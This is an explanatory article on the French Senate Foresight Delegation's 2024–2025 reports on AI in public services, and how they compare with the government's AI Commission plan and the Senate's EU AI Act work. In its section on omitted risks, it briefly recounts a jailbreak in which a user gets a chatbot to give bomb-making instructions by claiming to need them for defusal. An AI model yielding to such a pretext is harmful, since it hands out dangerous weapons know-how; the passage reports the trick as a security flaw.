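# How the French Senate Foresight Delegation's AI reports were received and used in French AI policy

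## The Foresight Delegation and its five AI reports

Between April 2024 and February 2025, the Foresight Delegation of the French Senate, the upper house of parliament, published five reports on artificial intelligence (AI) in public services, covering taxes and benefits, health, education, local services and the environment. A commission of experts had given the government a national AI plan in March 2024, and the last two reports came out within days of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. With so much official advice in circulation, it is hard to establish whether anyone in government acted on the senators' recommendations.

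### The delegation and its powers

The delegation (*délégation sénatoriale à la prospective*) dates from 2009. It studies long-term questions and leaves the examination of bills to the Senate's standing committees. In April 2024 it had 36 members, ranging from Communists to conservatives. Christine Lavarde, a senator from the conservative party Les Républicains, chaired it during the AI report series and has said it has no counterpart in the National Assembly, the lower house.

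The delegation publishes information reports, which set out findings and proposals but do not change the law or commit money. Ministers are free to ignore them, and the full Senate does not vote on them. After examining the first AI report on 2 April 2024, the delegation's members unanimously adopted it and authorised its publication, which ended the formal procedure. A proposal goes further only if a minister takes it up or a member of parliament turns it into a bill or an amendment.

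The senators can influence policy informally. They question officials in hearings and bring what they learn to their other posts. Didier Rambaud, who co-wrote the first report, sat on the Senate's finance committee. His colleague Sylvie Vermeillet was a vice-president of the Senate, and the Senate's president had asked her to review parliamentary working methods.

Other official bodies were also working on AI. In September 2023 the government set up the AI Commission (*Commission de l'intelligence artificielle*), an expert group led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. The commission wrote the plan of March 2024. OPECST, a joint office of the National Assembly and the Senate, assesses scientific and technological choices. The Senate's European affairs committee examines draft EU laws and can propose resolutions on them.

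### The series

Two or three senators, called rapporteurs, wrote each report on the delegation's behalf. The health report, *L'IA et l'avenir du service public* (Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon, 2024), also includes the programme for the whole series, with the rapporteurs the delegation had chosen by May 2024.

| No. | Date | Subject | Rapporteurs (programme of May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 491 | 2 April 2024 | Taxes, benefits and fraud | Didier Rambaud (RDPI), Sylvie Vermeillet (Centrist Union) |
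| 611 | 21 May 2024 | Health | Christian Redon-Sarrazy (Socialist group), Anne Ventalon (Républicains) |
| 101 | 30 October 2024 | Education | Christian Bruyen (Républicains), Bernard Fialaire (RDSE) |
| 342 | 13 February 2025 | Local services | Amel Gacquerre (Centrist Union), Jean-Jacques Michau (Socialist group) |
| 379 | 20 February 2025 | Environment | Christine Lavarde (Républicains), Nadège Havet (RDPI), Jean-Baptiste Blanc (Républicains) |

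RDPI is the group close to President Macron, and RDSE is a small group in the centre-left Radical tradition. Every team crossed party lines. Four of the eleven rapporteurs belonged to Les Républicains or had attached themselves to that group. There were no Communist or Green rapporteurs, although the Communist Cécile Cukierman and the Green Yannick Jadot were vice-chairs of the delegation. The form of the advice also varies. The tax report closes with three broad priorities and the health report with four lines of action, while the report on local services has ten proposals.

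### Taxes, benefits and fraud

Rambaud and Vermeillet (2024) observed in *IA, impôts, prestations sociales et lutte contre la fraude* that tax offices and social security funds mostly process information, and so should be early users of AI. They examined the tax and public finance administration (DGFiP), customs, and the three funds that handle pensions, family benefits and social contributions, and found their use of AI timid. The family benefits fund had listed 167 possible uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, and the contributions fund had listed 60. Nearly all were office chores such as summarising and translating. The chatbots on trial could explain general rules but had no access to anyone's file. The two senators thought this access mattered most, because an assistant with a secure view of a citizen's file could complete a procedure on that person's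 behalf, and the state could then ask why the form existed at all.

The rapporteurs praised LLaMandement, a small tool that two people at the DGFiP built in under six months. It sorts the thousands of amendments that members of parliament table to the annual budget bill, finds similar ones and summarises them. Vermeillet told the delegation that it assigned amendments to the right office in 15 minutes, a job that used to take six to ten hours. The rapporteurs were much less enthusiastic about Albert, a generative AI tool that Dinum, the state's interministerial digital directorate, was building for public servants. Dinum had chosen a small French open model on sovereignty grounds. The senators thought this could be counterproductive where the tool handled only public information, since larger commercial models already gave better answers. For tax files and other sensitive data, they ruled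 out closed models and foreign clouds.

About half of the report covers fraud detection, where the senators were sceptical of the administration's claims. The DGFiP selected around half of its tax audits by data mining, which means cross-checking large files for anomalies, but those audits produced only €2 billion of the €15.2 billion in tax and penalties it assessed in 2023. Rambaud and Vermeillet suggested that most of this data mining was conventional software with little machine learning, and that it had automated the choice of audits without clearly improving detection. Outsiders could not check this because the DGFiP's performance indicator combines "AI and data mining" in one figure. The senators' explanation is plausible, but the figures cannot prove it. France had no rigorous estimate of total tax fraud, as the Court of Auditors had complained in 2023, so the share that any method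 catches is unknown.

The senators were less careful about the family benefits fund. Campaign groups had accused its risk-scoring algorithm of discriminating against the most vulnerable claimants. The senators found the charge hard to accept, because the fund's benefits go to vulnerable people by definition. They conceded that its statisticians had discretion over which of some 40 criteria to include, and argued that unsupervised machine learning, which finds patterns without examples labelled in advance, would remove the problem. It would not, because someone still decides which data to feed into the system and what to do with the households it singles out.

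### The swimming-pool project

The strongest evidence in the report is a DGFiP project, *Foncier innovant*. A swimming pool raises the property tax on a house, and many owners never declare theirs. The DGFiP used a deep-learning program (one that uses many-layered neural networks) to trace the outlines of buildings and pools in the national mapping institute's public aerial photographs. It then compared the outlines with the land register and planning declarations, and an official checked every mismatch. If a pool was real and untaxed, the owner received an invitation to put the matter right online. Google's cloud processed only the photographs, and the DGFiP ran the comparison with tax data on its own machines.

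Rambaud and Vermeillet report in *L'IA et l'avenir du service public*, the illustrated edition of the same report, that the project cost €24 million. In the 2022 pilot, which covered nine departments, the program flagged about 40,000 pools, of which 23,744 proved taxable and brought in €10 million. In 2023 the DGFiP extended the method to the 96 departments of metropolitan France, where about 170,000 further detections yielded 122,533 more taxable pools and a potential €43 million. Roughly four in ten detections during the pilot, and between a quarter and a third afterwards, led to no new tax, which is reason enough to keep the official involved.

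The senators called the success indisputable and considered that the project had paid for itself, with the sums assessed covering the initial investment almost twice over. They reached that ratio only by counting the €43 million, which the illustrated edition labels as potential and which includes arrears for past years. The €10 million from the pilot covers less than half of the cost, and only €4 million of it recurs annually. The extra property tax goes to the communes, whereas a state modernisation fund paid half the bill. The project may well have recovered its cost since, but the figures in April 2024 did not yet show it.

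The rapporteurs were interested in the method rather than the money, which they described as trivial compared with the losses from tax fraud. A small team had proved that the technique worked and had trained its own specialists with help from outside contractors, and the DGFiP could now look for undeclared verandas or garden sheds in the same way. They drew similar lessons from a customs project that analysed X-ray images of parcels and detected cannabis and cocaine with about 80% accuracy, though customs had not yet put it into service. That project also raised what they called the dilemma of efficiency. If AI found a hundred times more smuggling, customs could not process the cases, and ports that searched every container would lose trade to less strict ones. A state able to detect nearly all offences would therefore have to decide openly how many to let through.

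### Budget savings and human decisions

The recommendations have three priorities: identify the uses, clarify the objectives and provide the resources. On uses, Rambaud and Vermeillet distinguished tasks where a probable answer is good enough, such as spotting fraud or handling text, from tasks with a single right answer, such as calculating a tax or deciding who qualifies for a benefit. They would not use AI for the second kind, which conventional software already does well.

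They were unusually blunt about objectives, writing that productivity gains must turn into budget savings and that the state should openly acknowledge this aim. They added that this would not automatically affect employment, since AI replaces tasks before it replaces jobs. That reassurance is hard to reconcile with their account of the previous wave of digital technology, during which the DGFiP lost 30,000 posts in fifteen years, a quarter of its staff.

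To improve coordination, the senators wanted a stronger Dinum, whose data department, Etalab, had about thirty staff, only four of them working specifically on AI. They suggested the DGFiP as lead agency for the finance ministry and thought it could share its computing power with the social security funds. They also wanted agencies to exchange data, as the law already allowed, and the state to lift its ban on its programmers using AI coding assistants.

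The senators' overriding rule, which they base on legal grounds, is that AI may propose but never decide. A neural network's answers vary and cannot be explained in terms a person could check, so a decision with legal effect that rested on them alone would conflict with equality before the law, the requirement that law be intelligible and the right to an effective remedy. The senators did not conclude that the state should reject every unexplainable output. They pointed out that judges and tax inspectors never fully explain their decisions either, and that a black box that finds tumours better than a doctor is still worth having. They settled on human primacy as the best available compromise.

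The rule already applied in tax matters, because French law forbids the DGFiP to open an audit or reassess a taxpayer on the basis of automated processing alone. But the rule does not address the influence software has on who is audited when it proposes half of all audits, regardless of who signs the order.

### Health

The health rapporteurs saw that gap more clearly. Guillaume Assié, one of the doctors they heard, warned that a diagnostic aid that works well can quickly become an automatic diagnosis. Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon concluded that it would be dangerous to leave clinicians with only formal power to decide. They contrasted a "robot doctor", which they feared, with an "augmented" carer who uses AI as one more instrument and can still question it. To question it, doctors and patients need to understand roughly how a system reaches its results and what its biases are.

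They found many experiments in the field but little routine use. Imaging was the exception, though the evidence there favoured combining AI with human readers. In a 2023 British study, an algorithm and human readers performed about equally on screening mammograms, while in two Swedish studies and a Hungarian one, adding AI to the reading process raised the number of cancers detected. At the university hospital in Rennes, software that reads X-rays for fractures had cut emergency patients' waiting time by 30%, although this figure comes from a regional television report on one hospital.

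Several things held back wider use of AI in health care. In one poll, only 44% of patients thought their doctor might use AI to treat them. Hospitals could win project grants to buy a tool but had no lasting budget to run it. Researchers waited an average of 18 months after launching a project to get the health data they needed.

The four lines of action answer these obstacles fairly directly:

- **Training.** Medical and paramedical courses should include AI, staff already in post should receive further training, and a new occupation of health AI operator could mediate between carers, patients and manufacturers.
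- **Data.** Researchers and start-ups should get faster access through simplified procedures, common technical standards and model contracts, with a larger role for the Health Data Hub, the national platform for health data.
- **Ethics.** Developers should build ethical requirements in from the design stage, and Cnil, the data protection authority, needs more capacity to investigate.
- **Money.** Health should receive a significant share of the investment that the AI Commission had proposed, France should speed up its secure sovereign cloud, and hospitals could have a dedicated fund to buy and maintain software.

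The two reports differ on savings. Rambaud and Vermeillet wanted efficiency gains to be reflected in the budget. Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon observed that nothing determines whether the time and money saved will go into lower spending, longer conversations with patients, clinical research or a lighter workload, and they did not choose between these uses.

### Subjects and risks left out

None of the five volumes is about policing, justice or defence, the areas of government where a mistake by AI, or its deliberate abuse, could do most harm to a person's liberty. Rambaud and Vermeillet themselves described facial recognition, predictive justice and autonomous drones as generally more sensitive than anything in tax administration.

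The tax and health reports also contain nothing on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, such as help with building weapons of mass destruction or systems that escape human control. The tax report covers confidentiality, reliability, explainability and bias. It comes closest to catastrophic risks in a short box on security flaws, which explains how a user can trick a chatbot into giving bomb-making instructions by claiming to need them to defuse a bomb. The health report adds the loss of professional skills and the danger of false data, and it describes an AI that could take complete charge of a patient as out of reach for now. The omission follows from the design of the series. Lavarde's foreword presents AI as a tool about which people hold too many fantasies, and a sector-by-sector study of how tax inspectors or radiologists might use it has no obvious place for dangers that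 arise in the laboratories where companies develop it.

### Attributed uses and matching measures

An information report is not binding, so its influence can appear only in what other people later write or decide. An attributed use is a later text or decision that cites one of the delegation's reports. A matching measure is a later decision that resembles a recommendation without citing the report. The resemblance may mean that an official read the senators' work, or that officials and senators independently had the same fairly obvious idea.

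For these reports, the second explanation is often more likely. Rambaud and Vermeillet wrote that the issues were already known and that the AI Commission had just set them out. They had heard from its two chairs a week earlier, and they endorsed its proposals to give Cnil more resources and to let every public servant try a secure language model. If a minister later did either, the idea could have come from the Commission. In other cases, the practice predated the report. The DGFiP, for example, had extended the swimming-pool project a year before the senators praised it. A match between a proposal and later policy would be stronger evidence of influence where the proposal is distinctive enough to trace to a report, such as making the DGFiP the lead agency on AI at the finance ministry or creating the job of health AI operator.

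## The reports compared with the government's AI Commission, 2024 to 2025

When a later policy resembles the senators' advice, the AI Commission is the most likely alternative source. It reported three weeks before the delegation published its first volume, covered many of the same topics and was working at the government's request.

### The Commission's plan

Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, asked the AI Commission to help put France at the forefront of AI. The commission submitted its report to President Macron on 13 March 2024, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from CASD, a French centre for secure data access. The commission's 15 experts included its leaders, Aghion and Bouverot, as well as Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the French model developer Mistral AI. Fifteen rapporteurs assisted them. The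 commission heard more than 600 people and collected about 7,000 answers through a public consultation app.

The AI Commission's *IA : notre ambition pour la France* (2024), or "AI: our ambition for France", contains 25 recommendations, each with a five-year cost and at least one government department to lead it. The Commission asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years, which it said was 0.3% of public spending. The itemised costs total a little over €27 billion, so the annual figure is rounded down. The largest items are €7.7 billion for a European chip industry, €5.5 billion for the digital capacity of public services and €3.6 billion for digital companies and business transformation. The Commission also proposed a €10 billion "France & AI" investment fund, with €3 billion from the state and €7 billion from private investors.

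The Commission estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to France's annual output after ten years. The delegation's reports on tax, health and local services all reprint this estimate, credited to the Commission, on a shared page of definitions. At this stage, the documented influence was the Commission's influence on the senators.

### The hearing of 26 March 2024

OPECST and the delegation heard the two co-chairs together on 26 March, a week before the delegation adopted its tax report. The minutes, OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), list seven of the delegation's eleven AI rapporteurs as present, including at least one from each of the five teams. Lavarde opened by announcing the tax report and further reports on health, education, the environment and local areas, so the delegation had chosen its subjects before the co-chairs took questions.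 OPECST was preparing its own study of the technology, which Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin later completed with 18 recommendations.

The first issue discussed was money. Lavarde mentioned the strain on public finances, and Aghion argued that the plan was affordable because public spending was due to rise by more than €200 billion over five years. He said the government had to choose which spending should grow faster. He contrasted the proposal with the roughly €3 billion of public money that France had committed to AI over eight years. Alexandre Sabatou, a member of the National Assembly, doubted that even €25 billion could weaken the dominance of the American technology giants when OpenAI alone was worth more than €100 billion. Aghion replied that public money would draw in private investment, as it had when France built its railways, but this left open whether the fund was big enough.

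Senator Sonia de La Provôté objected that the Commission seemed to see patient protection as slowing innovation. She thought early work on ethics and legal liability would reduce that effect. Bouverot answered that the Cnil should keep its protective role, but that researchers should no longer need its permission before using health data. Instead, they would be responsible for complying with the rules, and the authorities would check afterwards. She warned that France might otherwise come to rely on medical tools that companies had developed elsewhere.

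The co-chairs answered practical questions less fully. Pascale Gruny asked how rural communes could pay for AI and protect their civil registers from cyberattacks. Anne Ventalon asked whether AI could help areas short of doctors. Neither got an answer. Sylvie Vermeillet asked about deepfakes and about the resources public bodies would need to keep up with fraudsters. On deepfakes, Bouverot suggested watermarks and penalties for fraudulent use, but she did not address the question about resources.

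Ventalon and her co-rapporteur, Redon-Sarrazy, took up her question in the health report two months later. They noted that 30.2% of the population lived in a "medical desert" and that France had about 5,000 telemedicine booths, most of them in pharmacies. They concluded that AI could interpret the readings taken in the booths and save doctors some time, but could not make up for the shortage of doctors.

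The hearing ended without a decision on who would monitor the plan. The Commission had written that its measures would need a review every year, or twice a year if the technology kept moving so fast. Pierre Henriet, OPECST's first vice-president, asked how the co-chairs intended to steer the implementation. Bouverot asked in return whether the Commission could request follow-up work, perhaps every six months. Aghion said they would need parliament's help and wanted AI to become a cause of national unity, like defence, that would outlast changes of government. Lavarde replied that parliament passes laws and checks their application, and that the Commission could also take an interest in what became of its report.

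Lavarde's answer was narrower than it needed to be. The French constitution also charges parliament with overseeing the government and evaluating public policy, and most of the Commission's plan consisted of spending and administration. A committee could have taken on a twice-yearly review without waiting for a bill.

### Public servants and automated decisions

The tax and health reports overlap with the Commission's plan on several points, though neither puts a cost on its own proposals.

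| Subject | AI Commission | Foresight Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| AI model for all public servants | Recommendation 9.5, within a €5.5 billion item | Support in the tax report |
| Computing power | Recommendation 14: reserve the equivalent of 20,000 high-end Nvidia chips for French users | Support in the tax report, which adds that the DGFiP could share its own capacity |
| Cnil's resources | Recommendation 15: increase them | Support in the tax and health reports |
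| Cnil's mandate and prior authorisation | Recommendation 15: add an innovation objective and abolish some authorisations | "Less consensual" in the tax report; a different route in the health report |
| Training | Recommendation 6: AI in all higher education courses, €1.2 billion | Medical and paramedical courses, plus training for staff in post |

Recommendation 9.5 is the closest match. The Commission wanted the state to make a general-purpose language model available on secure infrastructure from the summer of 2024, let any public servant try it at work, and collect data on how they used it. Rambaud and Vermeillet endorsed it with data protection in mind. They thought that to experiment safely, administrations needed to run models on their own machines rather than in the cloud, and so needed enough computing power to do so.

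The Commission presented Albert as a building block that each service could refine with its own data, whereas the senators questioned the choice of a small French model for work that involved only public information. Both wanted a stronger central digital team.

The Commission was also less strict about automation than Rambaud and Vermeillet, whose rule was that AI may propose but never decide. The Commission expected automating certain tasks to improve quality and efficiency, though it considered it essential that citizens could always turn to a person or department responsible for a decision. That wording would allow software to make the decision as long as an official was responsible for it, which Rambaud and Vermeillet's rule would forbid.

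The Commission wanted staff to spend the time saved on their public service mission, while the two senators wanted productivity gains to produce budget savings. Yet the senators set no savings target against the €5.5 billion that the Commission wanted to spend on public digital services, so it is hard to see how they would have judged whether the investment had paid off.

### Health data and the Cnil

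The two senators supported more money for the Cnil but did not endorse the rest of recommendation 15. They said there was less agreement on changing the Cnil's mandate and ending prior authorisation, and that neither proposal concerned tax administration, where specific rules already governed the use of personal data. That was a reasonable limit for a report on tax, but it left the dispute to their colleagues working on health.

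Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon thought researchers could get faster access to health data without fundamental change to data protection. They wanted the Cnil to make more use of reference methodologies, which are standard sets of conditions for common types of research. A team that declares it meets the conditions can skip the full authorisation procedure. Such simplified procedures already accounted for 72% of access to the national health data system.

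The other projects go through two reviews. An ethics and scientific committee has one month to give its opinion, and the Cnil then has two months to decide. Each can extend its deadline once, so the reviews can take up to six months. Once a project had permission, researchers waited another 10 to 12 months for the data. The senators took these figures from Jérôme Marchand-Arvier's December 2023 report for the government.

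On those numbers, the senators had the better diagnosis, because abolishing prior authorisation would shorten the first stage but not the longer one. The health report's common technical standards and model contracts were aimed at the longer stage. The Commission was aware of the obstacles there, observing that hospitals tried to earn money from their data individually and that their ethics committees were too small to handle every request. It set aside €3 billion for data sharing and other improvements in care. But at the hearing Bouverot and Aghion emphasised the Cnil's procedure.

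The Commission's health chapter also contains evidence that would have strengthened the senators' case for an "augmented" carer. It cites a 2023 study of radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI assistance improved diagnoses on average when the doctor was uncertain. It made them worse when the doctor was very confident, because it sometimes led the doctor to abandon a correct view. If that finding holds more widely, hospitals need to keep a doctor in charge and also know when that doctor should consult the software.

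### A fivefold error

In the health report, Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon wrote that the Commission proposed to invest "5 milliards d'euros sur 5 ans", or €5 billion over five years, but it had proposed €5 billion a year for five years. Aghion had said so at the hearing, which Ventalon attended, and Sabatou had given the total as €25 billion. Most likely, someone dropped the words "per year".

The error matters because the two senators then asked for a "significant share" of this money for health. The Commission had already allotted €3 billion to its recommendation on care, which is about 11% of the actual plan but would have been 60% of the one the senators described. They may therefore have been asking for less than the Commission had already offered. The health report is not a reliable source for the Commission's budget, and a later document that repeated the error might well have copied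 it from there.

### Local services, schools and the environment

None of the Commission's 25 recommendations is specifically about how local authorities should adopt AI, and national departments lead all of them. The Commission mentioned local authorities in passing, saying that Albert was to be tested at local public service counters and that local authorities could run projects linking school with after-school activities. Gruny had pointed to this gap in questions that went unanswered, and the delegation gave the subject a whole report.

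Gacquerre and Michau drew on a 2024 survey of 289 local authorities and public bodies by the Data Publica observatory. More of them had started an AI project or planned to within the year, and 29% of the projects concerned administrative management, against 11% for dealings with the public. The rapporteurs found that most uses were still experimental and aimed at efficiency rather than new services. The main constraint was that many authorities had nobody able to run an AI project, and some could not even find out what was on the market. National investment in chips and computing centres does little to solve these problems.

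The Commission gave schools more attention. It proposed €1 billion over five years for recommendation 11, which covers individual use of AI by teachers and pupils, large-scale experiments and evaluation. In the short term, it wanted the education system to encourage teachers to use AI in preparing lessons, make that use secure, and help pupils use AI intelligently. In the medium term, schools would test integrating AI more deeply and carefully evaluate the teaching methods and equipment this required.

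Its main example was tutoring, which works well in small groups but is expensive. An AI tutor could adapt to each pupil, be available at any hour and tell the teacher which parts of a lesson the class had not understood. In early 2024, the Commission acknowledged that models were expensive and poor at spotting errors in reasoning, that many pupils lacked a suitable device, and that nobody knew whether tutoring would still work without an adult beside the pupil.

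Bernard Fialaire asked the co-chairs whether schools should introduce specific lessons on AI, and how quickly. Aghion recommended teaching good and bad uses of AI from primary school onwards and bringing AI into every field of study, but he gave no timetable. Bouverot spoke mainly about attracting girls to science. Fialaire later co-wrote the education report, a full volume on a subject the Commission had covered in three pages.

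The co-chairs admitted they had not done enough on the environment. Senator Ghislaine Senée asked whether anyone had modelled AI's demand for energy, water and rare earths against the national plan for adapting to climate change. Bouverot regretted that the Commission had been unable to cover the issue better and said little data was available. Aghion added that AI and the environment probably deserved a separate report. The Commission had proposed €100 million for environmental transparency, low-impact models and green uses of AI, less than 0.4% of the total spending it proposed.

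The delegation published such a report in February 2025. Lavarde had announced its subject at the start of the hearing where Aghion spoke, so the report was probably not a response to him.

### The objection about risks

A civil-society counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), played on the title of the Commission's report and argued that the Commission had neglected the risks of AI. That charge is too broad, because the Commission discussed bias, leaks of confidential information, cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies. It also proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

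The objection is stronger for the most extreme risks. In its summary, the Commission had dismissed "horror scenarios" and written that today's systems would not lead to the end of humanity, but that claim covers only the systems of 2024. Elsewhere the Commission expected machines to gradually overtake people in more and more areas, at an uncertain date. Its pessimistic scenario for that future includes weakened democracy, displaced workers and concentrated wealth, but not people losing control of the machines. The budget reflects the same priorities, with €15 million for a system to evaluate AI and €7.7 billion for chips.

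The delegation is open to the same criticism, since its tax and health reports also leave out catastrophic risks, and no member of parliament raised them at the hearing. But its omission is easier to defend, because the Commission, not the delegation, advised the government to help build more powerful systems. The delegation was often more cautious than the Commission about the ordinary risks of automation. Gacquerre and Michau, for instance, examined six risks of local AI, including rising costs, dehumanised services and threats to civil liberties.

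## OPECST, the European affairs committee and the Paris summit, 2023 to 2025

By the time the delegation published its first volume in April 2024, the Senate's European affairs committee had already told the government what it wanted from the EU's AI Act, and OPECST had begun a study of AI. The three bodies covered related subjects and shared some members, so they had good reason to use one another's findings.

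### The Senate's demands on the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, banning some uses, imposing checks on "high-risk" systems, requiring transparency for others and leaving the rest alone. Gattolin, Morin-Desailly and colleagues (2023), four senators from three political groups, examined the draft in *Pour un déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle conforme aux valeurs européennes*, which the European affairs committee adopted on 30 March 2023. They supported this risk-based approach but wanted a longer list of bans and a more precise definition of high risk. With the law committee's approval, their proposals became the Senate's *Résolution européenne relative à la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen* (2023) on 9 May.

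A European resolution carries more weight than an information report because it sets objectives for ministers in negotiations with other member states. *L'impact du Sénat sur l'élaboration des textes européens*, by the committee's chairman, Rapin (2024), describes the procedure. Each chamber has eight weeks to signal that it intends to take a position on a draft EU law. If a chamber does so, the government should avoid committing itself in Brussels and, if necessary, ask to postpone the vote. Ministers can still disregard the resolution, but an office attached to the prime minister reports back on what became of it, which does not happen with the delegation's reports.

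The table compares the Senate's main demands with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

| Senate's demand in 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| The OECD's definition of an AI system | Yes, in nearly the same words |
| Specific duties for developers of general-purpose AI | Yes, with stricter duties for the most powerful models |
| A ban on social scoring by companies as well as public bodies | Yes |
| A public register of public bodies that use high-risk AI | Yes, with a closed section for the police |
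| An exemption for defence and national security | Yes |
| A general ban on emotion recognition | Partly: the ban covers workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| A ban on remote biometric identification in public that goes beyond real-time use | Partly: the ban covers live use by police, with exceptions, while later searches are legal under conditions |
| High-risk status for AI used in medical research | No: systems built only for research are exempt |
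| High-risk status for social media algorithms that promote disinformation | No |
| Assessment by an outside body as the general rule | No: most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves |

Rapin concluded that the compromise met most of the Senate's demands and named outside assessment as the only exception. He counted the AI resolution among the 11 of that year's 18 European resolutions that negotiators had followed wholly or mostly. His conclusion is a little generous, and he was judging the influence of his own committee. The Senate also failed to get high-risk status for medical research and social media algorithms, and two of its proposed bans were much reduced in the compromise. Outside assessment was arguably its most important demand, since a company that checks its own product has an obvious interest in passing it.

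Even where the final law included what the Senate wanted, the resolution may not have been the reason. Member states had agreed a common position in late 2022, months before the senators reported. The clearest case is the specific duties for developers of general-purpose models, which the Senate asked the government to support but which became law despite the government's objections. Rapin records that France, along with Germany and Italy, held out for looser rules to protect the growth of European AI companies. Rambaud and Vermeillet add that France was worried about Mistral AI. France wanted to limit what developers had to publish about their training data and to raise the threshold for the stricter duties. It lifted its reservations only in early February 2024.

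The National Assembly's European affairs committee acted later still, adopting an opinion by Le Grip (2023), *Avis politique sur le règlement établissant des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle*, on 15 November 2023, less than a month before negotiators reached their political agreement.

### The delegation's reading of the Act

Rambaud and Vermeillet devoted a full-page box to the Act in their tax report and expected it to have little effect on taxes and benefits. They saw one point to watch, the ban on social scoring, which was aimed mainly at systems like China's social credit but could be read broadly to cover any score attached to a person's file. They called that reading unthinkable because it would in effect outlaw computing in public services. They gave the points-based driving licence and Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, as examples.

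They were right about the ban. The Act forbids scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics only if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated part of their lives. Taking points off a driver's licence for speeding leads to neither.

But Rambaud and Vermeillet overlooked a more important provision, which classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to judge whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Their examples of high-risk fields include health, education, recruitment, policing and justice, but not benefits. A year earlier, Gattolin and colleagues had listed access to public services, including social benefits, among the areas the draft Act treated as high-risk, and the final Act kept that category.

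They opposed using AI to decide eligibility anyway, so the omission did not affect that part of their advice. It matters more for the family benefits fund, whose algorithm selects claimants for checks that can lead to a demand for repayment. It is debatable whether such a tool counts as high-risk, but a report on benefits and fraud should at least have raised the question.

The health report, the delegation's second, contains a plainer mistake. Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon correctly classed systems that control access to care as high-risk, but wrote that providers of high-risk services who broke the rules could be fined €35 million or 7% of turnover, which they saw as a strong incentive to set high ethical standards. Article 99 of the Act sets that ceiling for prohibited uses. The maximum for providers of high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with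 more lenient treatment for small firms. Rambaud and Vermeillet had correctly applied the larger figure to banned systems in the delegation's first report, seven weeks earlier.

The argument still holds at the lower figure, which would hurt most makers of medical software. The rapporteurs' request for the Cnil to have more investigators and expertise also still holds, since fines deter companies only if someone can discover the breaches.

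Neither of the delegation's reports mentions the European affairs committee's work in its passage on the Act, even where the two bodies agreed. The committee had recommended the Cnil as the main authority for enforcing the Act in France, and both reports gave the Cnil a central role. By May 2024, three of the delegation's eleven AI rapporteurs (Gacquerre, Havet and Lavarde) also sat on the committee.

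The delegation drew on other Senate work. The health rapporteurs took their figure for medical deserts from a 2022 report by the Senate's regional planning committee, and they attended a round table on AI in health that the social affairs committee held in March 2024. They don't seem to have sought their colleagues' help with European law, where they needed it more.

### The Senate and the Act's postponement

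The European affairs committee continued to work on the Act after the EU adopted it. In April 2025, a Senate resolution called for strict application of the EU's digital rules. In May, the committee's rapporteurs issued an opinion on the code of practice for AI, asking the European Commission to clarify how copyright applied to AI.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the Act as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. *L'omnibus numérique européen* (Morin-Desailly and Daniel, 2026) gave the committee's response on 13 May 2026. EU negotiators had settled the AI part of the package six days earlier, so the senators could do little more than comment on it. They still had a chance to influence the changes to data protection law, because negotiators were not due to begin final talks on those before the summer.

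The AI agreement postponed duties on high-risk systems that should have applied from 2 August 2026, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Morin-Desailly and Daniel accepted a delay to fixed dates, which gives companies legal certainty, but described the need for one as a relative failure of European decision-making. The Senate's *Résolution européenne sur la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen* (2026), which became final on 19 June, had three further complaints:

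- Negotiators had also delayed the labelling of AI-generated content by six months.
- They had taken machinery out of the Act's scope without an impact study to show that the separate law on machines protected people equally well.
- They had given the EU's AI Office exclusive power over certain systems, which would prevent national authorities from investigating even when the Office chose not to.

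The senators welcomed a new ban on "nudification", the use of AI to produce sexual images of people without their consent. They regretted that negotiators had not also banned systems that can generate child sexual abuse material.

The delay weakens the health report's argument further. Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon had counted on the Act's fines to make providers follow the rules, but those fines cannot enforce high-risk duties that do not yet apply. Until they do, patients and benefit claimants have to rely on older law.

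The 2026 resolution is also relevant to the health report's call for faster access to health data. The Senate opposed widening the legal definition of scientific research to include work done purely for commercial gain, and it rejected any privilege for AI in the use of personal data without sufficient safeguards. The resolution is compatible with the health report, because the health rapporteurs wanted simpler procedures under the existing principles of data protection. Neither text supports a new legal exemption for start-ups.

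The resolution's preamble lists seven earlier Senate reports, some more than ten years old. Morin-Desailly wrote or co-wrote four of the seven. The preamble also lists a report on European AI by Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, but nothing by the Foresight Delegation or OPECST.

Most of the delegation's volumes were not closely related to the subject, so their absence from the resolution is easy to understand, but the volume on AI and the environment was relevant. The resolution deplores the omnibus's neglect of AI's use of water and raw materials, and it invites the Commission to consider targets for cutting energy consumption. Lavarde and Havet had co-written the environment volume 15 months earlier, and both were members of the committee that drafted the resolution. They may have influenced this passage, but it does not cite their report.

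### OPECST's study of the technology

The governing bodies of both chambers asked OPECST for a study at the same time. OPECST's president, Stéphane Piednoir, called this procedure rare at the 28 November 2024 meeting that examined the study, according to the minutes (*Compte rendu n° 198*, 2024). OPECST had said in advance, in minutes on the Assemblée nationale's website, that its approach would complement the delegation's. It expected the two bodies to share the task of informing the public and dispelling fantasies about AI, which was also Lavarde's stated aim for the delegation's series.

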